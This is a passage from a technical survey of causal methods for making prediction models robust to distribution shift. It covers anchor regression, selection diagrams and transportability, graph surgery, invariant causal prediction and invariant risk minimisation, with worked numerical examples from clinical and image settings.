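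Most hospitals would care about the average error as well as the worst. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model of the same form as the one above, in which each environment draws its own s at random. If the draws have mean zero, the causal predictor is at least as good on average as least squares on the pooled training data. If they have some other mean, it is guaranteed to do better only when s varies enough. In the lactate example, suppose future values of s have mean 1, the training value. The average error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is then (1 + Var(s))/2, so the causal predictor has a lower average error only if the variance of s exceeds 1.

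Varied training data can also replace the graph. If the training set has equal numbers of records from s = 1 and s = −1, the two opposite relations between lactate and severity cancel. Ordinary least squares on both inputs then returns X₁ exactly, even though no one has specified which variable causes which.

### What has to hold

The first condition is that the target's own mechanism stays the same. If s stays at 1 but the mechanism for severity changes to Y := −X₁ + U, the causal predictor misses by −2X₁ + U and has an error of 5. The predictor that uses lactate has an error of 1.5, because lactate still reflects how ill the patient is, whatever made her ill. Relying on causes assumes that P(Y | X₁) is stable, whereas relying on effects assumes that P(X₂ | Y) is. A doctor might reasonably expect a laboratory test to stay reliable in a new setting more than a risk factor whose influence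 depends on local treatment. The two changes in this example are equally sparse, since each alters one of the three mechanisms.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that one can test invariance only across the training environments, so training data cannot confirm that this condition holds at a new hospital.

The records also have to include all the causal parents. Suppose severity also depends on an unrecorded cause unrelated to X₁, such as the type of infection. Its influence acts as part of the noise, which does no harm while the mix of infections stays the same. But if the new hospital's mix raises average severity by 2 units, the squared error of the causal predictor rises by 4.

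A hidden confounder causes more trouble. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example with one input X and a hidden variable H:

X := A + H + noise
Y := X + 2H + noise

A is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares estimates it as about 1.67, because X and H tend to be high together in the training data. So regressing Y on its causal parent X no longer recovers the causal coefficient, and P(Y | X) changes when someone intervenes on X.

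The true coefficient, if it were known, would still be the minimax choice for arbitrary interventions on X, but it does worse than least squares when the shift is small. If an outside influence fixes A at a value t, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 whatever t is. The least-squares coefficient has an error of 3.2 at t = 0, and its error exceeds 5 only when t is above 2 or below −2. The causal coefficient also does not protect against changes in the hidden confounder H. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the confounder, and the causal coefficient did worse than ordinary least squares at every size of shift.

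Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) show in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that using an effect of the target as an input is a special case of this problem. They take a model with the same arrows as the lactate example and treat the noise in Y as a hidden variable that enters both Y and X₂. The rewritten model gives the same training data and the same results when someone shifts X₂, although its arrows differ. They require a causal model only to produce the right training and test distributions, so its other causal claims may be false. Arguing for robustness therefore takes less causal knowledge than answering Pearl's questions about policies and individual patients.

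Christiansen and colleagues point out a difficulty that is easy to miss in linear examples. If an intervention pushes the inputs outside the range of the training data, predictions there depend on an assumption about how the relation continues. P(temperature | altitude) may be the same in both countries, but a model trained on valley stations has to extrapolate to predict temperatures on the peaks. The method they propose assumes that the curve continues as a straight line.

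### Anchor regression for shifts of limited size

Real shifts have limits, and the best predictor for a limited set of shifts is often not the causal one. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proves that even among inputs with a stable relation to the target, using all of them can give a larger worst-case error than using only some. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) shows that when the causal function is not the minimax solution, the distance between the two is bounded and depends on the strength of the confounding.

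Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression as a compromise. It requires training records labelled with an anchor, meaning a variable such as the hospital, year or laboratory batch that influences the system without being influenced by it. Nobody needs to know the anchor when the model is in use. For any candidate predictor, the method splits each prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder. With hospitals as the anchor, the first part is the average error in that patient's hospital. The method then minimises

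(mean square of the remainder) + γ × (mean square of the part that the anchor predicts).

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and γ = 0 ignores the differences between hospital averages. As γ grows, the method pushes the average error in every hospital towards zero. In the limit, it becomes instrumental-variables regression, an older technique from econometrics that recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the target only through the inputs and varies them enough.

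The lactate example illustrates this compromise when s is still 1 and the data contain equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, one whose laboratory reads 1 unit too high and one whose laboratory reads 1 unit too low. The predictor (1 − b)X₁ + bX₂ is then off by b units on average in each hospital, and b = 1/(2 + γ) minimises (1 − b)² + b² + γb². Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) gives lactate a weight of 1/3, and anchor regression with γ = 9 gives it a weight of 1/11. In a third hospital, whose laboratory reads 3 units too high, the mean squared error is 1.56 for least squares, 0.91 for anchor regression and 1 for the causal predictor. If the third laboratory is accurate, the errors are 0.56, 0.83 and 1. The causal predictor has a lower error than anchor regression only when the offset exceeds about 4.5 units.

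Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the penalised error equals the worst mean squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the system during training, up to √γ times as far. That is why γ = 9 covers an offset of 3 units when the training offsets were 1. The theorem holds even if the anchor directly affects the target or a hidden confounder, in which case the data generally do not determine the causal coefficients. In the confounded example above, with t = 1.8, anchor regression with γ = 5 has an error of about 4.3, compared with 4.7 for least squares and 5 for the causal coefficient.

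The theorem covers shifts that add something to a variable. It does not cover a change in s, which alters the strength of a relation, or an offset in a variable that the anchor never moved. *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (2023) extends the analysis to models whose coefficients vary at random, and again expresses the worst error as a weighted sum of errors that can be estimated.

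The analyst also has to choose γ. Bühlmann suggests either deciding in advance how strong a shift to guard against, or leaving out each training environment in turn and choosing the γ whose worst error across the left-out environments is smallest. Instead of a causal graph, anchor regression therefore requires more modest domain knowledge about which past differences resemble future ones and roughly how much larger the future ones might be.

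### Is causal structure necessary?

The minimax result shows that causal knowledge is sufficient for robustness to certain shifts. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that it is also necessary, because any learning algorithm with a guarantee of OOD generalisation "must implicitly encode causal structure". His theorem divides the inputs into causally invariant features and spurious ones, which are specific to an environment. According to the theorem, any predictor that uses a spurious feature has a higher worst-case error than the best causal predictor, while a predictor that uses the causal features attains the best causal error in every environment. ERM on a single environment will use spurious features if they help there, and will therefore fail elsewhere.

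The first part contains the claim of necessity, and its proof depends on Fokoué's definition of a spurious feature as one whose relation to the target differs in some environment, "otherwise S would be invariant and hence causal". But an invariant feature need not be a cause. If s never changes, lactate has a stable relation to severity in every environment and is still an effect of it. The proof therefore establishes only that a predictor can go wrong if it uses a relation that changes.

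Even that does not always follow. In a family of two environments, s = 1 and s = 2, the expected severity for a given lactate reading drops from 2X₂/3 to 4X₂/9, so lactate is spurious by Fokoué's definition. Yet the predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2 has an error of 0.5 in both environments, half that of the causal predictor. Fokoué would have to assume that the family includes shifts large enough to make lactate useless or misleading. The second part also depends on an assumption about the shift, that the equation for the target is the same everywhere, and it fails when Y becomes −X₁ + U. His definition of generalisation is also loose. It requires the error to stay within some constant of the best causal error, but the constant can be any size, so a predictor that relies on lactate meets the definition whenever s has a limited range.

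Fokoué's first simulation has the same weakness. The target is Y := 2U + Z + noise, where U and Z are hidden. The "causal" feature is U plus noise, and the spurious feature is sZ plus noise, with s = 1 in training and s = −1 in the test. ERM on the two features had a test error about 18 times its training error, while the causally adjusted predictor had a ratio of 1.06. ERM fails because s reverses, but the size of the failure depends on the amount of noise. With variance 1 for every noise term, the same equations give ERM a ratio of about 1.6.

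The comparison is also uneven, since Fokoué gave Z to the causal predictor but not to ERM. Given Z and enough data, least squares would be as stable as the causal predictor, because the spurious feature adds nothing once Z is known and would get a weight of zero. The feature labelled causal also does not appear in the equation for Y. It is an effect of U, so changing it would not change Y, and it is useful only because its relation to U stays fixed.

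In another simulation, the shape of an image predicts its label with about 85% accuracy, while its colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. ERM fell to 14% accuracy on the test data. This result also depends on the choice of test. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in the test data, a classifier that used only colour would have beaten one that used only shape.

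Fokoué concludes that larger models and more data will not solve the problem. However, the third part of his theorem concerns ERM on a single environment, so it does not support a conclusion about models trained on many environments. In the lactate example, adding data from a second, suitably different environment was enough for ordinary least squares to find the causal predictor.

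## How can a known causal graph carry a prediction to a new setting?

A predictor that uses only the causal parents gives up every other input, no matter which mechanism will change. Someone who knows where two environments differ can often keep more inputs. Pearl and Elias Bareinboim devised the selection diagram to represent this knowledge, and *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) applies it to the results of experiments. A selection diagram is a causal graph that covers both environments, with extra nodes drawn as squares. An arrow from a square to a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the two. An analyst who leaves out a square assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both, and one who put a square on every variable could transfer nothing.

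### Three diagrams and three corrections

Suppose that a treatment helps 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones. A randomised trial in Los Angeles enrolled equal numbers of each, so the treatment helped 20% overall. New York's population is 80% old. If the only square points at age, the effect in New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z),

where z is the age group and the star marks New York. The effect within each age group comes from the trial and the size of each group from New York's records, which gives 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

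Demographers have reweighted results in this way for about a century, as Pearl and Bareinboim note. The diagram adds the condition under which the reweighting is correct, that no square points at the outcome. Suppose that many old New Yorkers take another drug that interferes with the treatment, so the treatment helps only 15% of the city's old people. The true figure is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 15% = 14%. The reweighted estimate is further from this than the trial's raw 20%, and nobody could discover the error from the trial and New York's age statistics. When a square points at the outcome, researchers have to estimate the effect in New York itself, either from a new trial or from ordinary records that include every common cause of treatment and outcome.

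Now suppose that neither city recorded age. Both recorded language proficiency, which affects neither the treatment nor the outcome but rises with age. In Los Angeles 20% of the young and 80% of the old are proficient. Four in five proficient patients are therefore old, and the treatment helps 26% of the proficient and 14% of the rest. In New York 68% of people are proficient. One explanation is that New Yorkers have the same mix of ages and learn the language earlier. The square then points at proficiency, and the right correction is none at all:

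P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)) = 20%.

Another explanation is that New Yorkers are older and learn at the usual age. The square then points to age. A proficiency rate of 68% implies that 80% of New Yorkers are old, so the effect there is 26%. Reweighting by proficiency as if it were age gives 0.68 × 26% + 0.32 × 14%, or about 22%, which is wrong under both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that nobody can distinguish the two explanations from the recorded variables, because age was not recorded.

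The third case involves a variable that the treatment changes. A drug acts on a disease partly through a blood marker such as cholesterol, and the marker responds differently in the new population. The correct formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x).

Suppose the trial found a low marker in half of the treated patients, and 60% of those recovered, against 20% of the other treated patients, for an overall recovery rate of 40%. If the marker is low in 70% of the people who take the drug in the new population, the estimated recovery rate under treatment is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The age formula would instead use the share of low markers among everybody, including people who don't take the drug. If a quarter of the new population take it, and 10% of the others have a low marker, that share is 25% and the formula gives 30%.

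The 48% figure relies on observational data from the new population, where nobody was assigned the drug. If people who take the drug also diet, part of the improvement in their markers comes from the diet, and 48% is too high. A second trial that measured only the marker would avoid this problem but cost more.

One graphical test covers all three cases. The analyst deletes the arrows into the treatment and checks whether the treatment and some set of measured variables block every path from the squares to the outcome. If they do, the effects within the groups defined by these variables are the same in both environments, and only the sizes of the groups under treatment remain to be found. If the test fails, the do-calculus may still produce a formula. The analyst rewrites the query until the squares appear only in terms without a do(), which can be estimated from the new environment's ordinary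 records. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) credits Bareinboim and Pearl with proving that this criterion is necessary as well as sufficient for causal effects, so if no such rewriting exists, the diagram and the data do not determine the effect.

Pearl and Bareinboim admit that the knowledge behind the squares is "more demanding" than the knowledge behind an ordinary causal graph. Standard methods can test whether a diagram is compatible with the data, but both diagrams for the language example would pass. Pearl and Bareinboim also leave aside measurement error, small samples and doubts about the graph itself.

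### Predicting when a policy changes

Pearl and Bareinboim show that when two cities differ only in who gets the treatment, an analyst estimating its effect can ignore the difference, because randomisation in the trial removes it. The same kind of difference can be a serious problem for a predictor. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. The paper assumes that the biology is the same everywhere and that prescribing varies between hospitals, so the only square, which marks a mechanism that can differ, points at aspirin.

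In an invented example, half of the patients smoke, and 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. Doctors at hospital A prescribe aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. A patient there who has chest pain despite taking aspirin has a 51% risk of cancer, partly because a patient on aspirin probably smokes. A model trained at hospital A on aspirin use and chest pain would learn this figure and apply it at other hospitals.

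One remedy, which Subbaswamy and colleagues call graph pruning, is to drop inputs until the remaining ones have a stable relation to the target. In this graph, that removes every input. The relation between aspirin use and cancer depends on the prescribing policy, and so does the relation between pain and cancer, because aspirin affects pain. The pruned model therefore predicts the overall rate, 10%, for every patient.

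Subbaswamy and colleagues propose graph surgery instead. It predicts as if somebody had set each patient's aspirin use from outside, which cuts the arrows into aspirin from smoking and from the square:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor depends on the prescribing policy. For a patient with pain despite aspirin, the weights are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 with cancer and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without it, so the risk of cancer is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 40%.

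| Share of smokers / non-smokers whom the hospital gives aspirin | True risk | Trained at A on both inputs | Graph surgery | Graph pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% (hospital A) | 51% | 51% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% / 50% | 40% | 51% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% / 80% | 25% | 51% | 40% | 10% |

Surgery gives the same answer everywhere, but that answer is exactly right only where aspirin use is unrelated to smoking. In simulations with this graph, Subbaswamy and colleagues found that ordinary least squares had the lowest error close to the training environments, but its error grew quickly further away. Surgery and pruning both had stable errors, and surgery's was lower.

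The expert supplies the graph and the squares. An algorithm then finds the predictions under intervention that the training data determine, and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that it finds a stable predictor of this kind whenever one exists, and that it succeeds on strictly more problems than pruning. The additional problems include some in which the target's own mechanism changes. If cancer rates varied between hospitals, the algorithm would keep only P(pain | cancer, aspirin) and in effect assume a 50% prior probability of cancer. The predicted risk in the example would then be 86%, which is stable across hospitals but inaccurate at most of them.

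Records from one hospital cannot show whether the squares are in the right places. With records from several hospitals, an analyst could check whether P(pain | cancer, aspirin) is the same in all of them, but not whether it will be the same in the next one. Suppose the next hospital records only severe pain, which affects 30% of patients on aspirin who have cancer and 2% of those who don't. Even if that hospital prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, the true risk of cancer for a patient on aspirin with recorded pain is about 63%, while graph surgery still gives 40%.

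Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested surgery on a problem where the true graph was unknown. They used 17,379 hourly records from a bike-sharing scheme to predict rentals from the weather. Within each of two years, they tested on each season in turn after training on the other three. They guessed that hidden factors linked to the time of year affect both weather and rentals, and that the mechanisms for temperature, humidity and wind change with the season. Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Anchor regression, which does not need a full graph, had the lowest in the other five, once in a tie with least squares. In two tests surgery did worse than all three other methods. Its squared error averaged 34.7 over the eight tests, against 33.9 for least squares and 33.5 for anchor regression. Using a guessed graph therefore gave no overall improvement here, although the seasons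 may have differed too little for a stable predictor to help.

### Choosing inputs for clinical models

Medical researchers have mostly used causal knowledge in a simpler way, to decide which inputs to include. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) screened 1,761 articles and found 18 that proposed or applied methods for building clinical prediction models that work in new populations. Most of the 18 relied on data alone, for example by pooling data from several hospitals or reweighting patients, and a minority relied on causal knowledge.

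Piccininni and colleagues, whose 2020 proposal is among the 18, use only causes of the outcome as inputs. According to the review, they do this because the probability of an effect given its cause is the same in any population. That claim is too strong, because how the causes produce the outcome can also change. The rule also suits prognosis better than diagnosis. It allows a model to predict heart disease from age and family history, which are causes, but not to diagnose lung cancer from a cough and a chest X-ray, which are effects.

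Lemmon and colleagues instead consider the outcome's Markov blanket, meaning its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects. Once a model has these inputs, no other variable in the graph can improve its predictions. Ploddi and colleagues classify both approaches as causal predictor selection, but in the sepsis example the causes-only rule drops lactate and the Markov blanket keeps it. Keeping lactate harms predictions if the effect of sepsis on lactate reverses. The Markov blanket is the best set of inputs for data from the training distribution, but knowing it is not enough to determine which of its relations will hold in a new setting.

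Other proposals ask the expert mainly to identify what differs between settings. Bellamy and colleagues look for shortcut features, which are inputs associated with the outcome only because of the site, such as a watermark on the images from a hospital that admitted only COVID-19 patients. Removing one requires knowledge of how the images were produced, but not a full causal graph. The model stays as fragile as before if the expert misses a shortcut, and removing a real symptom by mistake reduces accuracy everywhere. Comparing hospitals can expose a shortcut if the training data cover more than one.

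Ploddi and colleagues found that knowledge-based methods generally rely on a correctly specified causal structure. They noted that clinical researchers rarely use these methods, and called for comparing them on simulated and real data.

### When the graph does not settle the answer

A diagram that does not determine an exact answer may still narrow the range of possible answers. If nobody knew New York's age distribution in the first example, the treatment's effect there would have to lie between 10% and 30%. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) apply this idea to a predictor's error in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. They look for the largest error in the new environment that is consistent with the selection diagram and the training data.

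Their method represents each mechanism as a neural network. Where the diagram has no square on a mechanism, the networks for that mechanism share weights between the two environments. The networks for the training environments must also reproduce the training data. An optimiser then adjusts the remaining free parameters in the new environment to maximise the predictor's error. Given enough data, a correct diagram and a successful search, the result is the tightest upper bound on that error that this information allows.

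A simulated example shows why the bound is useful. Ten yes-or-no causes determine the target, except that a hidden factor flips it 20% of the time. A feature W tracks the hidden factor almost perfectly in training but not in the new environment. Another feature, Z, is an effect of the target that copies it 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. A predictor that used the causes and W had an error of at most 4% in the two training environments and 49% in the new one. One that used only the causes had an error of 20% everywhere, and one that used only Z had errors of 3% to 5%. As long as Z is still generated the same way, it differs from the target at most 10% of the time, because it can differ only when it copies W.

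Jalaldoust and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of Alzheimer's disease in which the mechanism for blood pressure varied between hospitals. Predictors based on blood pressure, alone or together with treatments for hypertension and depression, did no better than chance in the worst case. A predictor based on a symptom of the disease, which the causes-only rule would have excluded, did better.

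The bound can also guide training. Jalaldoust and colleagues find the environment where the current predictor does worst, generate data from it, retrain the predictor on the worst cases found so far, and repeat until the search finds nothing much worse. On Colored MNIST, a set of digit images with unreliable colours, this reduced the worst-case error to about 25%, the same as for a classifier that saw the digits without colour. They caution that the comparison with methods that had no diagram is uneven.

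In that test, the researchers knew the diagram because the colouring followed a known recipe. They concede that needing a graph limits the method to a narrow class of problems, and that images and text are hard to reason about causally. Training data can refute part of a diagram, for instance if two training environments differ in a mechanism that should be the same in both, but they cannot show that the diagram is missing a square for the new environment. If the way Z copies the target changed there, the actual error could exceed the supposed maximum, and the hospital would have a false guarantee, which may be worse than none.

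### When the new setting measures different things

So far both environments have recorded the same variables, but hospitals often record different ones. Suppose that one hospital measures immune defences and sepsis, another measures sepsis and lactate, and a third has defences and lactate and wants to predict sepsis. If the graph is W → S → L, the third hospital can combine two borrowed mechanisms,

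P(S | W, L) ∝ P(S | W) × P(L | S),

although nobody has ever recorded all three variables together. With the equations used earlier, S := 2W + U₂ and L := S + U₃ with normal noise of equal size, the prediction is the average of 2W and L. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, note that a known graph always allows this if, for every variable, some environment records it together with its direct causes. The expert has to know that defences affect lactate only through sepsis. The third hospital can partly check this, because the borrowed mechanisms imply how strongly defences and lactate should be associated in its own records.

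Guo and colleagues then take a harder case. Lab A records only lifestyle, a blood test and the severity of a disease. Lab B records only the blood test and a gene, and wants to predict severity from them. At each level of the blood test, lab B's predictions averaged over the gene should equal lab A's averaged over lifestyle. Guo and colleagues prove that this condition is not enough to determine lab B's predictions, since predictors that satisfy it can differ by any amount.

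Their solution uses lab A's errors. Suppose that 20% of people carry a variant of the gene that makes the disease 2 units worse when the blood test is high. Lab A's model predicts the average for patients with a high blood test, so it is 1.6 too low for carriers and 0.4 too high for the others. The average cubed error is 0.2 × 1.6³ − 0.8 × 0.4³ = 0.768. Normal noise is symmetric, so it doesn't change this figure. Lab B can code carriers as 1 and everyone else as 0, and compute the average cubed deviation from the mean, 0.2 × 0.8³ − 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.096. The ratio of the two figures is 8, and its cube root, 2, is the effect of the variant. If lab A's average prediction at that level of the blood test is 5, lab B should predict 6.6 for carriers and 4.6 for everyone else. More generally, Guo and colleagues show that lab B can use the moments of lab A's errors to work out how steeply the outcome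 changes with the cause that lab A did not measure.

The method assumes that the distribution does not shift. The expert must know that lifestyle, the blood test and the gene are the causes of the disease, that they are independent of one another, and that the remaining noise is normally distributed and adds to the outcome. Each lab can check whether its own two inputs are independent, but neither can check whether lifestyle is independent of the gene. Guo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not claim a robust algorithm for real-world use. If the lopsided errors came from heavy drinking in 20% of patients, and the gene did nothing, lab B would still predict 6.6 for carriers whose expected severity is 5. Lab B could not discover the mistake because it has no outcome data of its own.

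## Can invariant relations be learned when no one supplies the graph?

The methods in the previous section need someone to draw a causal graph and mark where two environments differ. Several other methods need little more than a record of which environment each data point came from, such as the hospital that treated a patient. They search the training data for a relation between inputs and target that is the same in every environment. As long as the mechanism that produces the target never changes, the target's relation to its causal parents is one such relation, so the search may find a robust predictor without a graph.

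### Testing every subset of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method called invariant causal prediction. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, regress the target on that subset. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every environment, at a significance level α such as 5%.
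2. Discard every subset that fails the test.
3. Report the inputs that appear in all the remaining subsets.

The quicker of their two tests fits one regression to the pooled records. It then compares the errors in each environment with those in all the others, using a t-test for the mean and an F-test for the variance.

Take the model with weak defences X₁, severity Y := X₁ + U and lactate X₂ := sY + V. Suppose that s is 1 in hospital A and 2 in hospital B, and that B's patients also score 1 unit higher on X₁ on average. With plenty of records, the four subsets give these results:

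| Inputs used | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Error variance in A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 2 and 2 | fails |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 1 and 1 | passes |
| X₂ | 2X₂/3 | 4X₂/9 + 1/9 | 0.67 and 0.22 | fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | (X₁ + 2X₂)/5 | 0.5 and 0.2 | fails |

Only the subset containing X₁ alone passes, so the method returns weak defences as a cause of severity, although nobody specified the direction of any arrow. If the hospitals had differed only in s, severity would have had the same distribution in both, and the empty subset would have passed too. The method would then have returned no causes, because the empty subset contains no inputs.

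Write S* for the true set of causal parents and Ŝ for the reported set. The guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported input is a real cause. This is because S* is one of the subsets that the method tests, and the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. If S* survives, no input outside it can appear in all the surviving subsets, so none is reported. The guarantee does not cover causes that the method misses. Records from a single environment give an empty report, apart from false alarms, because nothing in them varies between environments.

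Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in the observational data, so the empty subset failed. After accounting for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene passed. The experimenters had not intervened on either gene, and the method does not require knowing where an intervention acted.

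The method does require some causal knowledge. The environments must not change the target's own equation, and the basic version assumes that no hidden confounder affects the target. The grouping also matters. If two hospitals are merged by mistake, the guarantee still holds, though the method may find fewer causes. But grouping patients by length of stay, which depends on how ill they were, can make even the true causes fail the test. Peters and colleagues therefore require a grouping variable that is not an effect of the target, such as one fixed before it.

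Two practical limits remain. The basic procedure tests every subset of the inputs, and the 28 intensive-care measurements have about 268 million subsets. When the inputs are pixels, no subset is likely to cause the outcome being predicted.

### Learning the features as well

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the features and the stable relation together. Its example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails on cows photographed at the beach. Suppose that 80% of the cow photographs from one country show pasture, and 90% of those from another. Pooling the photographs hides this difference, but keeping them separate shows that the link between cows and green backgrounds varies while the link between cows and their shape does not.

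Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation Φ, usually a neural network that turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w that acts on those features. Write Rₑ for the average error in environment e. The objective is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w. For squared error, this means that the average outcome among cases with the same features is the same in every environment.

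That condition is hard to optimise, because checking it involves solving another optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They fix the classifier at the number 1, so that Φ is the whole predictor, and measure whether multiplying all its predictions by a constant would reduce the error:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

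In the lactate example, suppose hospitals A and B differ only in s, which is 1 in A and 2 in B. The lactate predictor, (X₁ + X₂)/2, has an error of 0.5 in each hospital. Its total error is 1, against 2 for the causal predictor X₁, so ordinary training would select the lactate predictor. Its slope is 0 in hospital A. In hospital B its predictions are too spread out, and multiplying them by 0.71 would reduce the error, so the slope there is 2 and its square is 4. The causal predictor has a slope of 0 in both hospitals. With the penalty, the objective is therefore 1 + 4λ for the lactate predictor and 2 for the causal predictor, so training selects the causal predictor if λ is above 0.25.

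### Colored MNIST

The standard test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as 0–4 or 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that reads every digit correctly scores 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

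*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two yes-or-no inputs, one for shape and one for colour, to work out the ideal result of each method. ERM follows the colour, which is the better guide during training, and is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. IRM ignores the colour and is still right 75% of the time. In this case, IRM's practical penalty gives the same answer as its ideal condition.

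Real networks get fairly close. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, measured 67.1% for the original version of IRM, averaged over test environments with different colour rates. Such results depend on careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings, including a penalty weight λ of about 91,257, by random search over 50 trials. Kamath and colleagues point out that this search scored each candidate partly on the test environment, which would be unavailable in practice. When they trained IRM and ERM with random settings from the same range, IRM still had a clearly lower test error. But choosing the settings using only the training environments gave a model notably worse than one that always outputs zero.

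### How many environments does it take?

In the lactate example, two hospitals are not enough for IRM because the predictor (X₂ − X₁)/2 also satisfies IRM's condition. In both hospitals, the patients to whom it assigns a severity of z have an average severity of exactly z. Its errors are 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B, which add up to 2, the same total as for the causal predictor, so the objective has the same value for both. If s were −1 in a new hospital, (X₂ − X₁)/2 would have an error of 6.5, while the causal predictor would still have an error of 1. Adding a third training hospital with s = 3 rules out (X₂ − X₁)/2, which then fails the condition.

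In 2020, Krueger and colleagues proposed a variant called risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in error between environments. It would reject (X₂ − X₁)/2, but with a large penalty it would choose (X₁ + X₂)/2, whose error happens to be 0.5 in both hospitals. Risk extrapolation too needs the third hospital to arrive at X₁.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training environments IRM needs in a model of classification. In this model, each example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between environments. If the raw input is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when it has more than d training environments, barring exact coincidences. With d or fewer, it generally finds a predictor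 that relies on environmental features.

A few unstable features can add up to something that looks stable. Suppose that cow photographs from one country average 3 on greenness and 1 on brightness, and those from another country average 1 and 3. Camel photographs have the same averages with the signs reversed. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 4 for cows in both countries. IRM would accept the sum and use it to reduce training error. In a third country where cows average −1 on both features, a model relying on the sum would tend to label them as camels. Photographs have many background features, and few datasets have more environments than background features.

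Rosenfeld and colleagues found a worse problem when the input is a nonlinear function of the features. They constructed a predictor that ignores the environmental features close to the training data and uses them, as ERM would, everywhere else. It matches the best invariant predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training examples, and its IRM penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every example. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. IRM avoids this problem if the training environments cover the possible ones, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to do equally well in that case.

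The proof shows only that such a predictor exists; gradient descent may not find it. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so that the network can recognise each environment and memorise what to predict there. Still, the penalty alone does not rule the predictor out. If training does not produce it, the reason must be something else, such as a preference for simple functions.

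### A penalty that checks too little

Kamath and colleagues found a different flaw, which extra training environments need not remove. Let the shape agree with the label 90% of the time in every environment, and let the colour agree 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Shape is now the better guide everywhere. The squared errors (halved, as is common) are:

| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
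|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With an infinitely strong penalty, the practical version relies on colour even more than ERM does. This happens because the penalty checks a single number per environment, which shows only whether rescaling all the predictor's outputs would help. With labels coded as −1 and 1, the predictor outputs 0.956 if shape and colour both point to 1, and 0.294 if shape points to 1 and colour to −1. The average labels in these two groups are 0.946 and 0.385 in the first training environment, and 0.929 and 0.5 in the second. In both environments the predictor is too confident in the first group and not confident enough in the second, and the two errors cancel in the penalty. The predictor does not satisfy the ideal condition, because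 the average labels differ between environments.

Adding environments does not help if the colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. In tests with neural networks, which do not reach the exact optimum, the practical version did about as badly as ERM in this case.

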